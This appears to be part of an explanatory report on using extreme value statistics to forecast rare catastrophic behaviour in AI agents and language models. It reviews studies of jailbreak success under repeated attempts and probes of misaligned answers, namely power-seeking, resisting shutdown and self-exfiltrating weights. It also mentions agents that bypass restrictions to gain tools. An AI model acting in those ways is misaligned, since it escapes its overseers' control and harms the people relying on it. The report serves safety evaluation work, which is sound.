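Coles gives a short argument connecting the two results. By the theorem on maxima, F(x)^n is roughly exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/ψ]^(−1/ξ)) for some constants μ and ψ. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives −n log F(x) ≈ [1 + ξ(x − μ)/ψ]^(−1/ξ). For a high score x, −log F(x) is nearly equal to 1 − F(x), the chance of passing x, so that chance is proportional to the right-hand side. Dividing the chance of passing u + y by the chance of passing u cancels n and leaves the generalized Pareto formula, with σ = ψ + ξ(u − μ).

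| Shape ξ | How the tail falls | Highest possible score | A distribution with this tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Reaches zero at a finite score | u − σ/ξ | Uniform (ξ = −1) |
| Zero | By the same factor for every further unit | None | Exponential |
| Positive | By a smaller and smaller factor | None | Pareto |

With a shape of zero, an agent that has passed the threshold by 3 points is as likely to go one point further as an agent that has only just passed it. With a positive shape, the further an episode has gone, the further beyond that point it can be expected to go. This might describe an agent that gains access to more tools each time it bypasses a restriction. A negative shape might describe an agent whose permissions limit the damage it can do.

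Insurance claims can have a heavy tail. Smith and Weissman describe 393 claims by an oil company over 15 years. The largest claim made up 26% of the total cost, and the ten largest made up 55%. The average exceedance is σ/(1 − ξ) when ξ is below 1, and infinite when ξ is 1 or more.

The shape depends on the scoring scale as well as on the agent. If losses in dollars follow a Pareto distribution, which has a positive shape, their logarithms follow an exponential distribution, which has a shape of zero. An evaluator who scores harm by the number of digits in the loss will therefore find a lighter tail than one who scores the same episodes in dollars.

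### Peaks-over-threshold, step by step

The peaks-over-threshold method turns this theorem into an estimate. The evaluator begins with the score, which should be continuous and extend past the catastrophe level. With whole-number ratings from 1 to 10 and a threshold of 6, scores can exceed the threshold only by 1, 2, 3 or 4, which makes it hard to fit a smooth curve well. A cap on the scale causes a different problem. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows that if scores pile up at a maximum, the estimated shape tends to −1 as the threshold approaches that maximum, so the fit describes the end of the scale instead of a limit on the danger.

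Analysts then choose a threshold high enough to exclude ordinary scores, which would bias the fit because the theorem doesn't apply to them, but low enough that the few scores above it don't make the estimate too noisy. They commonly use two plots to find a compromise.

The mean-excess plot shows, for each possible threshold, how far the scores above it exceed it on average. If the exceedances follow a generalized Pareto distribution with shape parameter ξ below 1, the plot is a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ), so it is flat when ξ is zero and rises when ξ is positive. The analyst chooses the lowest threshold above which the plot looks straight.

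For the stability plot, the analyst fits the distribution at many thresholds and plots the estimated shape at each one. If the distribution holds above a threshold u, it also holds above any higher threshold v, with the same shape ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). The estimated shape should therefore stay roughly constant above a suitable threshold. *An R Package for Modelling Excess Lifetimes* (2023), which applies these methods to people who live past 100, describes this stability as the basis for extrapolating beyond the observed records.

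Choosing a threshold from either plot takes judgement, as *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) acknowledges. In Coles's example of 48 years of daily rainfall, the mean-excess plot curved until about 30 millimetres, was roughly straight from there to 60, and then dropped sharply. Coles chose a threshold of 30, which left 152 exceedances from 17,531 days, rather than 60, which only six days exceeded.

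Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, reviewed more than 40 automatic rules for choosing the threshold and found none entirely satisfactory. On one series of summer rainfall from Padua, the rules that fit a generalized Pareto curve chose thresholds from 13.6 to 53 millimetres and gave shape estimates from 0.07 to 0.24. The estimates of the daily rainfall to expect once in 100 years were much closer together, at 108 to 125 millimetres. This offers limited reassurance to an evaluator who has seen no catastrophe. The rainfall record covers 139 summers, so a once-in-100-years level lies within the range of the data, but the evaluator wants an estimate outside that range, where the shape matters far more.

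Once the threshold is fixed, the analyst estimates σ and ξ by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed exceedances most probable. For k exceedances y₁ to yₖ, a computer searches for the σ and ξ that maximise

−k log σ − (1 + 1/ξ) × Σ log(1 + ξyᵢ/σ)

where Σ means the sum over all k exceedances. The standard error of the estimated shape is about (1 + ξ)/√k, provided ξ is above −0.5.

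The analyst then checks the fit, usually by plotting the sorted exceedances against the values expected from the fitted curve. The points should lie close to a straight line. A formal test can supplement the plot, although Zhou found that such a test may pass even when there are too few exceedances to estimate the curve's shape reliably. These checks cover only the range of the observed scores. Coles regards a good fit there as a reasonable requirement for extrapolating beyond that range, but not as a justification for doing so.

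To estimate the rate of catastrophes, the analyst multiplies the share of episodes above the threshold by the fitted tail at the catastrophe level. If k of n episodes pass u and the catastrophe level is c, the estimate is

(k/n) × (1 + ξ(c − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The share k/n comes from a simple count and is usually fairly precise. All the extrapolation and most of the uncertainty are in the second factor.

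An estimate like this needs an interval, and the usual "plus or minus two standard errors" works badly. Coles estimated that the rainfall to expect once in 100 years was 106.3 millimetres, with a symmetrical 95% interval of 65.6 to 147.0. But rainfall had passed 65.6 millimetres six times in 48 years, so the lower end was hardly plausible. A better method, the profile likelihood, refits the other parameters for each possible value of the 100-year level and keeps the values for which the fit is not much worse than the best one. This gave an interval of 81.6 to 185.7, which raised the upper end, the part that matters most for disaster planning, by almost 40 millimetres. Coles adds that the true uncertainty could be much greater, because both intervals assume that the curve is correct beyond the data.

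### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator runs 2,000 episodes and 100 of them, a share of 0.05, score above the threshold u. The fitted scale is 1, the catastrophe level is u + 6, and no episode has reached that level.

If the shape is zero, the fitted tail at the catastrophe level is e^(−6), or about 0.0025. Multiplying by 0.05 gives about 1.2 catastrophes per 10,000 episodes. As in the earlier example, each further point cuts the number of episodes by 63%. If the shape is 0.2, the tail is (1 + 0.2 × 6)^(−5), or about 0.019, and the estimate rises to 9.7 per 10,000. If the shape is −0.2, the highest possible score is u + 1/0.2, or u + 5. This is below the catastrophe level, so the estimated rate is zero.

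| Shape | Share of exceedances that pass 6 | Catastrophes per 10,000 episodes | Catastrophes per million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.01% | 0.05 | 5 |
| 0 | 0.25% | 1.2 | 124 |
| 0.1 | 0.91% | 4.5 | 455 |
| 0.2 | 1.94% | 9.7 | 970 |

With 100 exceedances, the standard error of a shape estimate near zero is 1/√100, or 0.1. If the best estimate is zero, the 95% interval for the shape runs from about −0.2 to 0.2, which covers every row of the table. The same test results are consistent with an agent that causes a catastrophe in roughly one episode in a thousand and with an agent that can never cause one. The −0.2 row is possible only if no score has passed u + 5, since a single higher score would prove that limit wrong.

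This calculation keeps the scale at 1 for simplicity. In a real fit, the scale is uncertain too, and errors in the shape and scale partly cancel because data that lead to a higher shape usually lead to a lower scale. If the evaluator fixed the shape at 0.2 for exceedances whose true shape was zero, the best-fitting scale would be about 0.85 and the estimate would be about 6 per 10,000 instead of 9.7, which still leaves a very wide range.

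A test of this size is realistic, since Zhou's pilot study of toxic text also used 2,000 prompts for each condition and had 100 exceedances. Zhou calculates that an evaluator needs at least 393 exceedances from each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between their shapes. That takes 7,860 prompts per model if 5% of scores pass the threshold. Detecting a difference of 0.1, which changes the estimate in the table from 1.2 to 4.5 per 10,000, takes about 31,400 prompts per model. An analyst can avoid this uncertainty by fixing the shape at zero, much as Jones and colleagues do when they assume a Gumbel-type tail in their forecasts, but the accuracy of the estimate then depends on that assumption.

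Estimates based on different shapes also diverge quickly as the level rises above u. A shape of 0.2 gives about twice the rate that a shape of zero gives at u + 3, about eight times the rate at u + 6, and about 360 times at u + 12. A catastrophe level just above the worst observed score can therefore be estimated much more reliably than one far beyond it.

The fitted range has only a slightly lower upper end than counting gives. For 2,000 clean episodes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 15 per 10,000 without any assumption about the tail, while the fitted range extends to nearly 10 per 10,000. More episodes would help both methods. With 50,000 episodes and 2,500 exceedances, the standard error of the shape would fall to 0.02, and the fitted interval would be about 0.5 to 2.3 per 10,000. But if the true rate were 1.2 per 10,000, those episodes would contain about six actual catastrophes,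 and a count of six gives a similar interval of about 0.4 to 2.6.

The fit has a clearer advantage for much rarer events. At u + 12, a shape of zero gives a rate of about 0.3 per million. The 50,000 episodes would almost certainly contain no such event, so counting would give an upper bound of 60 per million, while the upper end of the fitted interval would be below 3 per million. This is a large improvement if the tail follows the fitted curve as far as u + 12, but the evaluator has no scores that high to check it against.

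Ahn and colleagues are more pessimistic. In their experiments with data drawn from an exact generalized Pareto distribution, the fitted estimate needed more samples than a plain count to reach the same accuracy, unless the probability was below about one in a million. They estimated the shape with a method designed for heavy tails, so the crossover point may be lower or higher for a maximum likelihood fit. Still, many of the failure rates developers care about are well above one in a million, where the case for extrapolating instead of running more episodes is weak.

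### How high must the threshold be?

The theorem on exceedances describes the limit as the threshold approaches the upper end of the distribution, but it doesn't specify how high the threshold must be for the formula to be a good approximation. The formula is exact at any threshold when scores are exponentially distributed, but for other distributions its accuracy can improve extremely slowly as the threshold rises.

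The normal distribution is the standard example of how a fitted tail can mislead. Its tail belongs to the Gumbel type, so the limiting shape is zero, but Belzile and Davison note that it approaches this limit so slowly that the shape is, for all practical purposes, negative. Their formula for the shape near a finite threshold gives about −0.2 for normally distributed scores when 5% of them pass the threshold, as in the worked example. A curve with that shape and the matching scale ends about four standard deviations above the mean. Normally distributed scores pass that point about once in 37,000 episodes, but an evaluator who took the curve literally would conclude that they never do. Even at a threshold that only one score in 1,000 passes, the shape is about −0.08.

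A large sample does not always solve this. Ahn and colleagues also tried a heavy-tailed distribution that resembles a generalized Pareto curve but does not match it exactly. At every threshold they tried, their estimate of a probability of about one in a million was still off by more than 10% after more than a billion samples.

In most data, scores change gradually from ordinary to extreme, so Belzile and Davison conclude that there is no "correct threshold". In theory, the share of scores above the threshold should shrink as the sample grows, which argues against always using the top 5%. But with limited data, a higher threshold is not necessarily better. In their simulations, the threshold that gave the best estimate of the 99.9th percentile usually left 10% to 13% of scores above it, because the gain in precision from extra data outweighed the bias. The best threshold for estimating a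 level far beyond the data may well be different, and an evaluator cannot find out without observations at that level.

Coles concedes that extrapolation takes "a leap of faith", since it assumes that the process that produces the data behaves smoothly beyond the highest value seen. The defence is that people have to build sea walls anyway, and a method with some mathematical justification is better than one with none. This argument is strong in the case of floods, because a hydrologist can't collect another 1,000 years of rainfall data before the wall is built. It is weaker for AI agents, because a developer can often run another 100,000 episodes, or choose tasks on which the dangerous action is more likely.

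## How well have tail forecasts predicted rare behaviour in language models?

Researchers can check a tail forecast by collecting a large set of results, fitting a curve to a small part of it and comparing the forecast with the rest. Jones and colleagues ran the main test of this kind on language models in February 2025, using as few as 100 queries to predict the worst result among up to 90,000. Their forecasts were clearly better than those of a simpler method, but the part of the test closest to AI agents used multiple-choice questions.

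### Scoring the query instead of the answer

A single answer is either harmful or harmless, so Jones and colleagues get a graded measure by scoring the query instead. The score is the query's elicitation probability, p, which is the probability that one sampled answer shows the behaviour in question. If a model complies with a harmful request twice in 1,000 attempts, p is about 0.002. An evaluator who asked once would almost certainly see a refusal, but the query is still far more dangerous than one with a p of one in a billion.

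They then convert p into an elicitation score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A p of one in a million gives a score of −2.6, a p of 0.01 gives −1.5, a p of 0.5 gives 0.37 and a p of 0.99 gives 4.6. The score has no upper limit, but any forecast score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.

### A line through ten points

The forecast uses only the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. If the set has m queries, the share of all queries that score at least as high as the i-th highest is roughly i/(m + 1). Jones and colleagues plot the logarithm of this share, S, against the score and fit a straight line by least squares:

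log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. For a deployment of n queries, the relevant score is the one that only one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives

ψ = −(log n + b)/a

Suppose the fitted line in an evaluation of 1,000 queries passes through a score of −2.0 at one query in 100 and −1.5 at one in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in queries then adds 0.5 to the score.

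| Queries (n) | Score that one in n exceeds | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0 | 37% |

A straight line here means the tail is exponential, with a shape parameter of zero. The Gumbel distribution has such a tail. Its chance of exceeding x is 1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)), which for large x is almost exactly e^(−(x−μ)/β), whose logarithm is linear in x. Jones and colleagues call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method.

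Extreme value theory allows two other types of tail, so the choice of this one needs a reason. The paper offers an analogy with training, in which a language model's error falls as a power of the amount of computation. Searching more queries for the worst one is a bit like more optimisation, so the worst query might follow a similar law. The analogy is suggestive but isn't a derivation, and the case for the method rests mainly on whether its forecasts come true. The assumption applies only to the score ψ. On the scale of p itself, the tail is bounded, because no probability can exceed 1.

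### Three quantities to forecast

The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. It roughly measures how effective the best jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its rules) will be. In the example, the forecast worst-query risk for 100,000 queries is 19%.

Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0.37, which the line in the example reaches at about one query in 5.4 million. This forecast is very sensitive to the line's slope. If the line still passes through −1.5 at one query in 1,000 but the score rises 30% more slowly or more quickly, an ordinary error when fitting a line to ten points, the worst-query forecast for 100,000 queries ranges from 11% to 29%, while the behaviour frequency ranges from one in 215 million to one in 740,000.

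Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one answer shows the behaviour when the model answers each of the n queries once. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the worst-query risk is 0.01% and no query comes near a threshold of 0.5, but the aggregate risk is 99.995%. For irreversible actions, developers usually need to know the aggregate risk.

### Forecasts of dangerous information

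In the larger experiment, which concerned misuse, Jones and colleagues chose ten chemical and nine biological topics and had a version of Claude without safety training write 100,000 queries on each. They measured the probability that a model would answer with one specific sentence containing harmful information, which they could calculate from the model's output probabilities without sampling answers. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, which are the versions before any training as an assistant.

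Most evaluation sets had between 100 and 1,000 queries, and the simulated deployments had 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, Jones and colleagues fitted a normal curve to all the scores in the evaluation set, which is equivalent to assuming −log p follows a log-normal distribution. Errors in the table are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal fit |
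|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, mean error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk, share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency, mean error | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk, mean error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, although 72% of them were within a factor of ten of the true value. The other 28% must therefore have been off by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 2,500. The method was usually fairly accurate but sometimes very wrong, and a developer with a single evaluation set can't tell which kind of forecast it has produced. Anthropic's summary of the study gives a figure of 86% within a factor of ten, but this applies only to forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

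Some error is unavoidable, because the worst of 90,000 queries depends on which queries arrive. The direction of the errors matters more for safety than their size. A forecast with no bias would be too low about half the time. The Gumbel-tail method tended to overestimate the risk, while the log-normal fit, which depends mostly on ordinary queries, usually underestimated it. Increasing the evaluation set from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the Gumbel-tail method's mean error in worst-query risk by 0.68 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.08 for the log-normal fit.

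The methods differ most in accuracy when forecasting behaviour frequency. Jones and colleagues tested this using the probability of a single key word, given the start of the harmful sentence, because the probabilities of whole sentences were too small to cross any useful threshold. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven, and the log-normal forecasts by roughly 2,000 to 11,000.

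However, the log-normal fit is a weak baseline. With 100,000 queries per topic, the lowest measurable frequency was one in 100,000 (a frequency of zero has no logarithm, so it can't enter the error). Jones and colleagues made forecasts only when the true frequency was below one in m, so with m = 1,000 evaluation queries, every measurable value lay between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. Guessing one in 10,000 every time, regardless of the data, would never have been off by more than one order of magnitude. If the true values were spread evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale, this guess would have had a mean error of 0.5, which is better than the method's 0.76.

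The fixed guess works only because the experiment set the range of true rates in advance. In a real deployment the rate might be one in a billion, and a fixed guess would be useless. But a range of two orders of magnitude is too narrow to show that the method can distinguish a one-in-a-million behaviour from a one-in-a-billion one, as a developer would want it to.

The aggregate-risk test used 1,000 evaluation queries and deployments of up to 500,000 queries. Jones and colleagues had only 100,000 queries for each topic, so they built the deployments by sampling from these with replacement. The largest deployments therefore repeated queries and contained none rarer than those in the original collection.

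### Sampling real answers

The probability of one fixed sentence is a poor substitute for the probability of a harmful answer, because a model can word the same instructions in thousands of ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote full answers to 10,000 queries, usually 100 for each, and they measured the share that contained the key word. They included only topics where no query in an initial sample had an elicitation probability of 0.5 or more.

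The mean error in worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Simply reporting the highest probability in the evaluation set gave an error of 0.47, a factor of about three. This comparison is more informative than the log-normal one because it shows how much extrapolating helps. In the cases that matter most, where no evaluation query passed 0.5 but some deployment query did, the forecast was above 0.5 in 75% of cases. Reporting the highest value seen would have missed all of them. However, the 75% figure doesn't measure false alarms. The deployments were also small, with 10,000 queries at most, and on some topics the plotted tail was not very straight.

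Jones and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts could help a tester with a fixed budget find the single most effective attack. The tester can have a cheap model write many attacks or an expensive one write fewer. Choosing by forecast gave the better model in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and this bias increased as the deployment grew.

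### Forecasts of misaligned actions

The second experiment is closer to the concerns about agents because nobody is attacking the model. Companies that build on a language model write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about its job and behaviour. An unlucky combination of instructions might make the model more likely to seek power or resist being switched off. Jones and colleagues examined whether results from a few hundred system prompts could predict the model's behaviour across tens of thousands.

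The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts, covering 21 fields of work, such as sales and medicine, and 15 tones of voice. They also had it write questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned. Of these, 41 were about power-seeking, 33 about self-preservation and 33 about self-exfiltration, in which a model moves its own weights or other important information to an outside location. In one power-seeking question, a government agency asks for help, and the model can either analyse data for existing policies or create new policies, which is the misaligned answer. Another question is whether the model would resist a temporary shutdown for updates.

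The experiment tests only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and keeps the question fixed while varying the system prompt. A system prompt's elicitation probability is the probability that the model picks the misaligned answer under that prompt. If this exceeds 0.5, a model that always gives its most likely answer will pick the misaligned one every time.

For worst-query risk, the Gumbel-tail forecasts had a mean error of 0.05, or five percentage points, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low in about 24% of cases, and the log-normal forecasts in about 90%. But these averages include questions on which some system prompt in the evaluation set had already produced the misaligned answer, so no forecast was needed. On questions where no evaluation prompt had raised the probability of that answer above 0.5, the mean errors were 0.14 for the Gumbel-tail forecasts and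 0.18 for the log-normal. An error of 0.14 is large near that threshold, because a developer who forecast a highest probability of 0.40 could easily find that the true figure was 0.54 and that some customers' versions of the model chose the misaligned action every time.

The advantage mostly disappeared when Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten questions into one score for each system prompt, using the mean, the geometric mean or the lowest probability. Averaged over these three methods, the log-normal fit had a slightly smaller error in probability than the fitted tail (0.06 against 0.07) but a larger error on the logarithmic scale (0.14 against 0.10). A fitted tail may help less in forecasting a broad tendency than in forecasting one specific action, but ten questions are weak evidence for this.

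For behaviour frequency, meaning the share of system prompts that pass 0.5, the mean error was 1.05 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 11), compared with 4.10 (a factor of more than 12,000) for the log-normal fit. If the forecast was one system prompt in 20,000, the truth might well have been one in 2,000. Increasing the number of evaluation prompts from 100 to 1,000 only reduced the error from 1.05 to 1.03. With 1,000 prompts, a fixed guess of one in 10,000 would probably have done about as well here too. Averaging the forecasts from many evaluation sets halved the error, but a developer normally has only one set.

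### What the experiment leaves untested

Choosing a misaligned answer from a list is very different from carrying out a misaligned action. A multiple-choice question supplies the bad option, whereas an agent has to come up with it while doing something else. A model that selects an answer accepting shutdown may resist when a shutdown would interrupt its task, and the reverse is also possible. Jones and colleagues warn that answers to multiple-choice questions might not reflect behaviour on open-ended prompts.

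The format also meant that measurement took unusually little computation. The model's choice depends only on the letter of its answer, so the researchers could read the probability of that letter directly. An agent may reach a dangerous action after dozens of tool calls, by any of a huge number of routes, so an evaluator can estimate its elicitation probability on a task only by running the whole episode many times. Running each of 1,000 tasks 100 times takes 100,000 episodes. Even then, if the agent does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 runs of a task on average, there is about a 90% chance that all 100 runs will be safe and the task will get the same score as a perfectly safe one.

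The forecasts also extrapolated only a short distance. The longest went from 100 queries to 90,000, a factor of 900 or just under three orders of magnitude, and most covered less. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, which they describe as only slightly more extrapolation on the logarithmic plot. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, about twice the longest distance they tested. A bend in the tail too small to matter over two or three orders of magnitude could make a forecast over six badly wrong.

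### Forecasting repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can try again, which calls for a different forecast. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate how many of a fixed set of harmful requests will succeed at least once as the number of attempts grows. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success and that these chances follow a beta distribution across requests. The number of times a request succeeds in a given number of attempts then follows a beta-binomial distribution, and they estimate its two parameters, α and β, by fitting it to the observed counts.

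Under this model, the share of requests that have never succeeded falls roughly as N^(−α), where N is the number of attempts at each request. If α is 0.3 and 40% of requests have failed on all of their first 100 attempts, the share that has still never succeeded after 1,000 attempts should be 0.4 × 10^(−0.3), or about 20%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) had derived the same kind of law for models' repeated attempts at ordinary problems.

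Feng and colleagues tested such forecasts on 159 harmful requests with 12 combinations of attack method, target model and judge. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts, with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points. Treating each request's observed success rate as its true rate gave an error of 12.04 points, because this method assumes that a request that failed 100 times will never succeed. One attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single attempts can be wrong for an attacker who keeps trying.

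These are good forecasts of common events over one order of magnitude. Between 72% and 100% of the requests had succeeded by the thousandth attempt. If no attempt had succeeded, the counts would all be zero and could not be used to estimate how the chances vary. The Gumbel-tail method can start from an evaluation with no failures, provided the evaluator can measure small elicitation probabilities.

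### Later work and multi-step agents

No published study appears to have made a tail forecast for a multi-step language-model agent and then checked it against a much larger set of episodes. Several papers from 2026 come close. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses risk estimates for individual queries to predict the highest risk in a set of unseen queries, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) covers prompts that make a model write far too much or repeat itself endlessly. Both study text output rather than multi-step agents. Pan and colleagues study such agents, but they estimate tail risk from samples to limit it as the agent works. Williams and colleagues replay realistic coding sessions, but they base their forecasts on failure counts rather than on extrapolating a tail.

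The only multi-step use of the Gumbel-tail method involves a toy program. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) trained a small neural network to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding traps. Each grid layout is one task, and its risk score is the agent's expected regret, meaning how far the agent's expected result falls short of the best possible one. They used 96 layouts to forecast the worst of 1,920, a factor of 20. They could calculate regret exactly because the grid is small and nothing in it happens at random. No evaluator could do that for an agent with access to a company's files and email. Schwarzer and Niekum also applied the method to language models, where its forecasts for real toxic prompts were too low for all 11 models they tested.

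## How can the fitted tail be wrong when test and deployment episodes are drawn alike?

A fitted tail can mislead even when a developer draws test episodes at random from the same stream of tasks the agent will meet in deployment. The sample may be too small, the scoring scale may distort the curve, or the test may happen to miss a rare kind of task. Two papers from 2026 examine these errors in language models, one using generalized Pareto curves and the other using the straight-line forecast of Jones and colleagues.

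### A difference that disappeared

Zhou tested whether the shape parameter adds information about a model beyond its mean and CVaR. Of two models with the same mean toxicity and CVaR, the one with the heavier tail would be more likely to write something far worse than anything in the test. Four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters each completed 30,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection that tends to provoke toxic text. The Detoxify classifier scored every completion from 0 to 1.

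Before this run, Zhou set the criteria for accepting a difference between two models' shapes. The models had to be practically equal in mean and in CVaR for the worst 10%, and each needed at least 500 exceedances. The generalized Pareto curve had to pass a goodness-of-fit test, and the estimated shape had to change by less than 0.05 when the threshold moved two percentage points either way. The shapes also had to differ by more than 0.10, with 95% intervals that did not overlap.

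A pilot study shows why the minimum sample size was necessary. Zhou ran one model on 2,000 prompts, then added random noise to the model's internal representation of its input and ran it again. The estimated shape rose by 0.28, from 0.69 to 0.97. In the earlier worked example of 2,000 agent episodes, raising the shape from zero to 0.28 would make the estimated catastrophe rate about 12 times higher. But when Zhou repeated the comparison with 30,000 prompts, the shapes were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

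The pilot passed the goodness-of-fit test because 100 exceedances can lie close to many different curves. A rough standard error would have given a better warning. The difference between two shape estimates, each from k exceedances, has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)√(2/k). For the pilot this is 0.26, so chance alone would produce a difference of 0.28 or more about a quarter of the time. Zhou also tried four levels of noise, which makes one large difference among them even less surprising.

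Turning this formula around gives the number of exceedances that each model needs:

k ≥ 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × (1 + ξ)² / Δ²

Here Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. If the shape is near zero, you need about 15.7/Δ² exceedances per model, or 1,570 for a difference of 0.10. If the shape is near 0.9, as it seemed to be in the pilot, you need about 5,700 per model for the same difference.

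Even these figures are minimums, because Zhou's rules are stricter than the test behind the formula. On simulated data with known shapes and about 1,500 exceedances per model, the rules detected a true difference of 0.15 in 90% of trials but one of 0.10 in only about 46%. Collecting 1,570 exceedances requires 31,400 episodes. If none of those episodes contained a catastrophe, the rule of three would already give an upper bound of about one in 10,000 on the catastrophe rate, without any fitted curve.

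### Scores with a ceiling

The shape estimates near 0.9 in the larger run were also misleading, even though the sample was big enough. The estimate for one model was 1.21, and a shape of 1 or more implies an infinite average exceedance, which is impossible when scores can't exceed 1. The table shows the estimates on the original scale and after Zhou converted each score s to its logit, log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit.

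| Model | Shape on the 0-to-1 scale, top 5% of scores | Shape on the logit scale, top 1% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | −0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | −0.10 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.21 | −0.18 |

The tails look heavy because of the scale, just as losses can look heavy-tailed in dollars but not in number of digits. Most completions score well below 0.01, where the logit is almost the same as the logarithm, so a tail that is exponential on the logit scale looks heavy on the original scale. It stops looking heavy near 1, because scores can't go any higher. Of Mistral-Nemo's top 1% of scores, 14% were above 0.9, and a fit to that top 1% on the original scale gave a shape of −1.01. The model's tail therefore seemed to end abruptly at this threshold, although it seemed extremely heavy at another.

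This time the goodness-of-fit test helped, rejecting the curve for three of the four models on the original scale and for none on the logit scale. Zhou concludes that the true tails are light, with shapes near zero. That seems right compared with 0.9, but the 95% interval for Mistral-Nemo's shape runs from −0.27 to −0.09, which excludes zero. The top 1% of 30,000 scores is also only about 300 exceedances, fewer than the 500 Zhou's own rules require.

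Taking the logit spreads out scores near the top of the scale, but it cannot restore distinctions that the scorer never made. Zhou gives three completions that Detoxify scored between 0.995 and 0.998: a violent threat in a piece of fiction, a rant about a losing football team and a quoted argument between passengers. On the logit scale, the gap between the lowest and highest is about 0.8, as large as the gap between 0.50 and 0.69. The accuracy of the fitted tail then depends on whether a difference of 0.003 in the classifier's output is meaningful. The problem is worse in an agent evaluation where a judge gives a 10 both for deleting a folder and for wiping a data centre, because the two scores are identical and no formula can separate them.

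The fit can also be poor when scores have no ceiling. Zhou rescored the completions by how improbable they were under another language model, a measure with no upper limit. The test rejected the generalized Pareto curve for every model at all three thresholds tried. Some of the highest-scoring completions were fragments of web code, stray end markers and odd formatting instructions. These are different kinds of text rather than more extreme versions of ordinary text, and a tail that mixes several kinds of output need not follow a single curve.

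### Choosing a threshold after seeing the results

Zhou compared the scores of all six pairs of models on the logit scale at five thresholds, from the top 5% of scores to the top 1%. At the top 3%, the fitted tail shapes of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139, and their intervals did not overlap. That pair met every rule except the one on stability, which no pair managed at the other four thresholds.

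Someone who had tried only the top 3%, or had tried all five thresholds and published only the most striking result, would have reported a difference between the models. That result failed the stability rule because Qwen's estimated shape varied widely with the threshold. Across a broader range of thresholds, the estimate's standard deviation was 0.168, larger than the apparent difference between the models. An agent evaluation could take the same precaution by publishing the catastrophe estimate at every reasonable threshold, so that readers can see if it ranges from, say, one in 2,000 to one in 200,000.

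No pair of models passed all the rules at any threshold. This is limited evidence against useful differences in shape, because five of the six pairs already differed too much in mean or CVaR to qualify. The remaining pair differed in shape by 0.095, just under the required 0.10. Zhou acknowledges that the study covers one dataset and that the rules have accepted only simulated differences, never a real one between language models. We therefore don't know how often the rules would reject a difference that matters. Zhou also changed the scale and the main threshold after seeing results. Those changes made a positive finding less likely here, but Zhou concedes that similar, reasonable-looking changes could produce a false positive elsewhere.

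### Errors in a straight-line forecast

Jones and colleagues assume that the shape is zero instead of estimating it, and draw a straight line through the ten highest scores. Schwarzer and Niekum analysed the gap between such a forecast and the actual worst score in deployment. They divide the error into parts due to random noise, curvature in the tail, and any rare, risky kind of input that the evaluation set lacks.

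The noise remains even if the tail is perfectly straight. The method estimates the chance of exceeding the highest of m scores as one in m + 1. On average, on a logarithmic scale, the true chance is smaller by a factor of about 1.8, while the error for lower-ranked scores is much smaller. The forecast scores therefore tend to rise too quickly with rarity. For a deployment 100 times as large as the evaluation set, the average forecast equals the worst score one would expect if the deployment were 460 times as large as the evaluation set.

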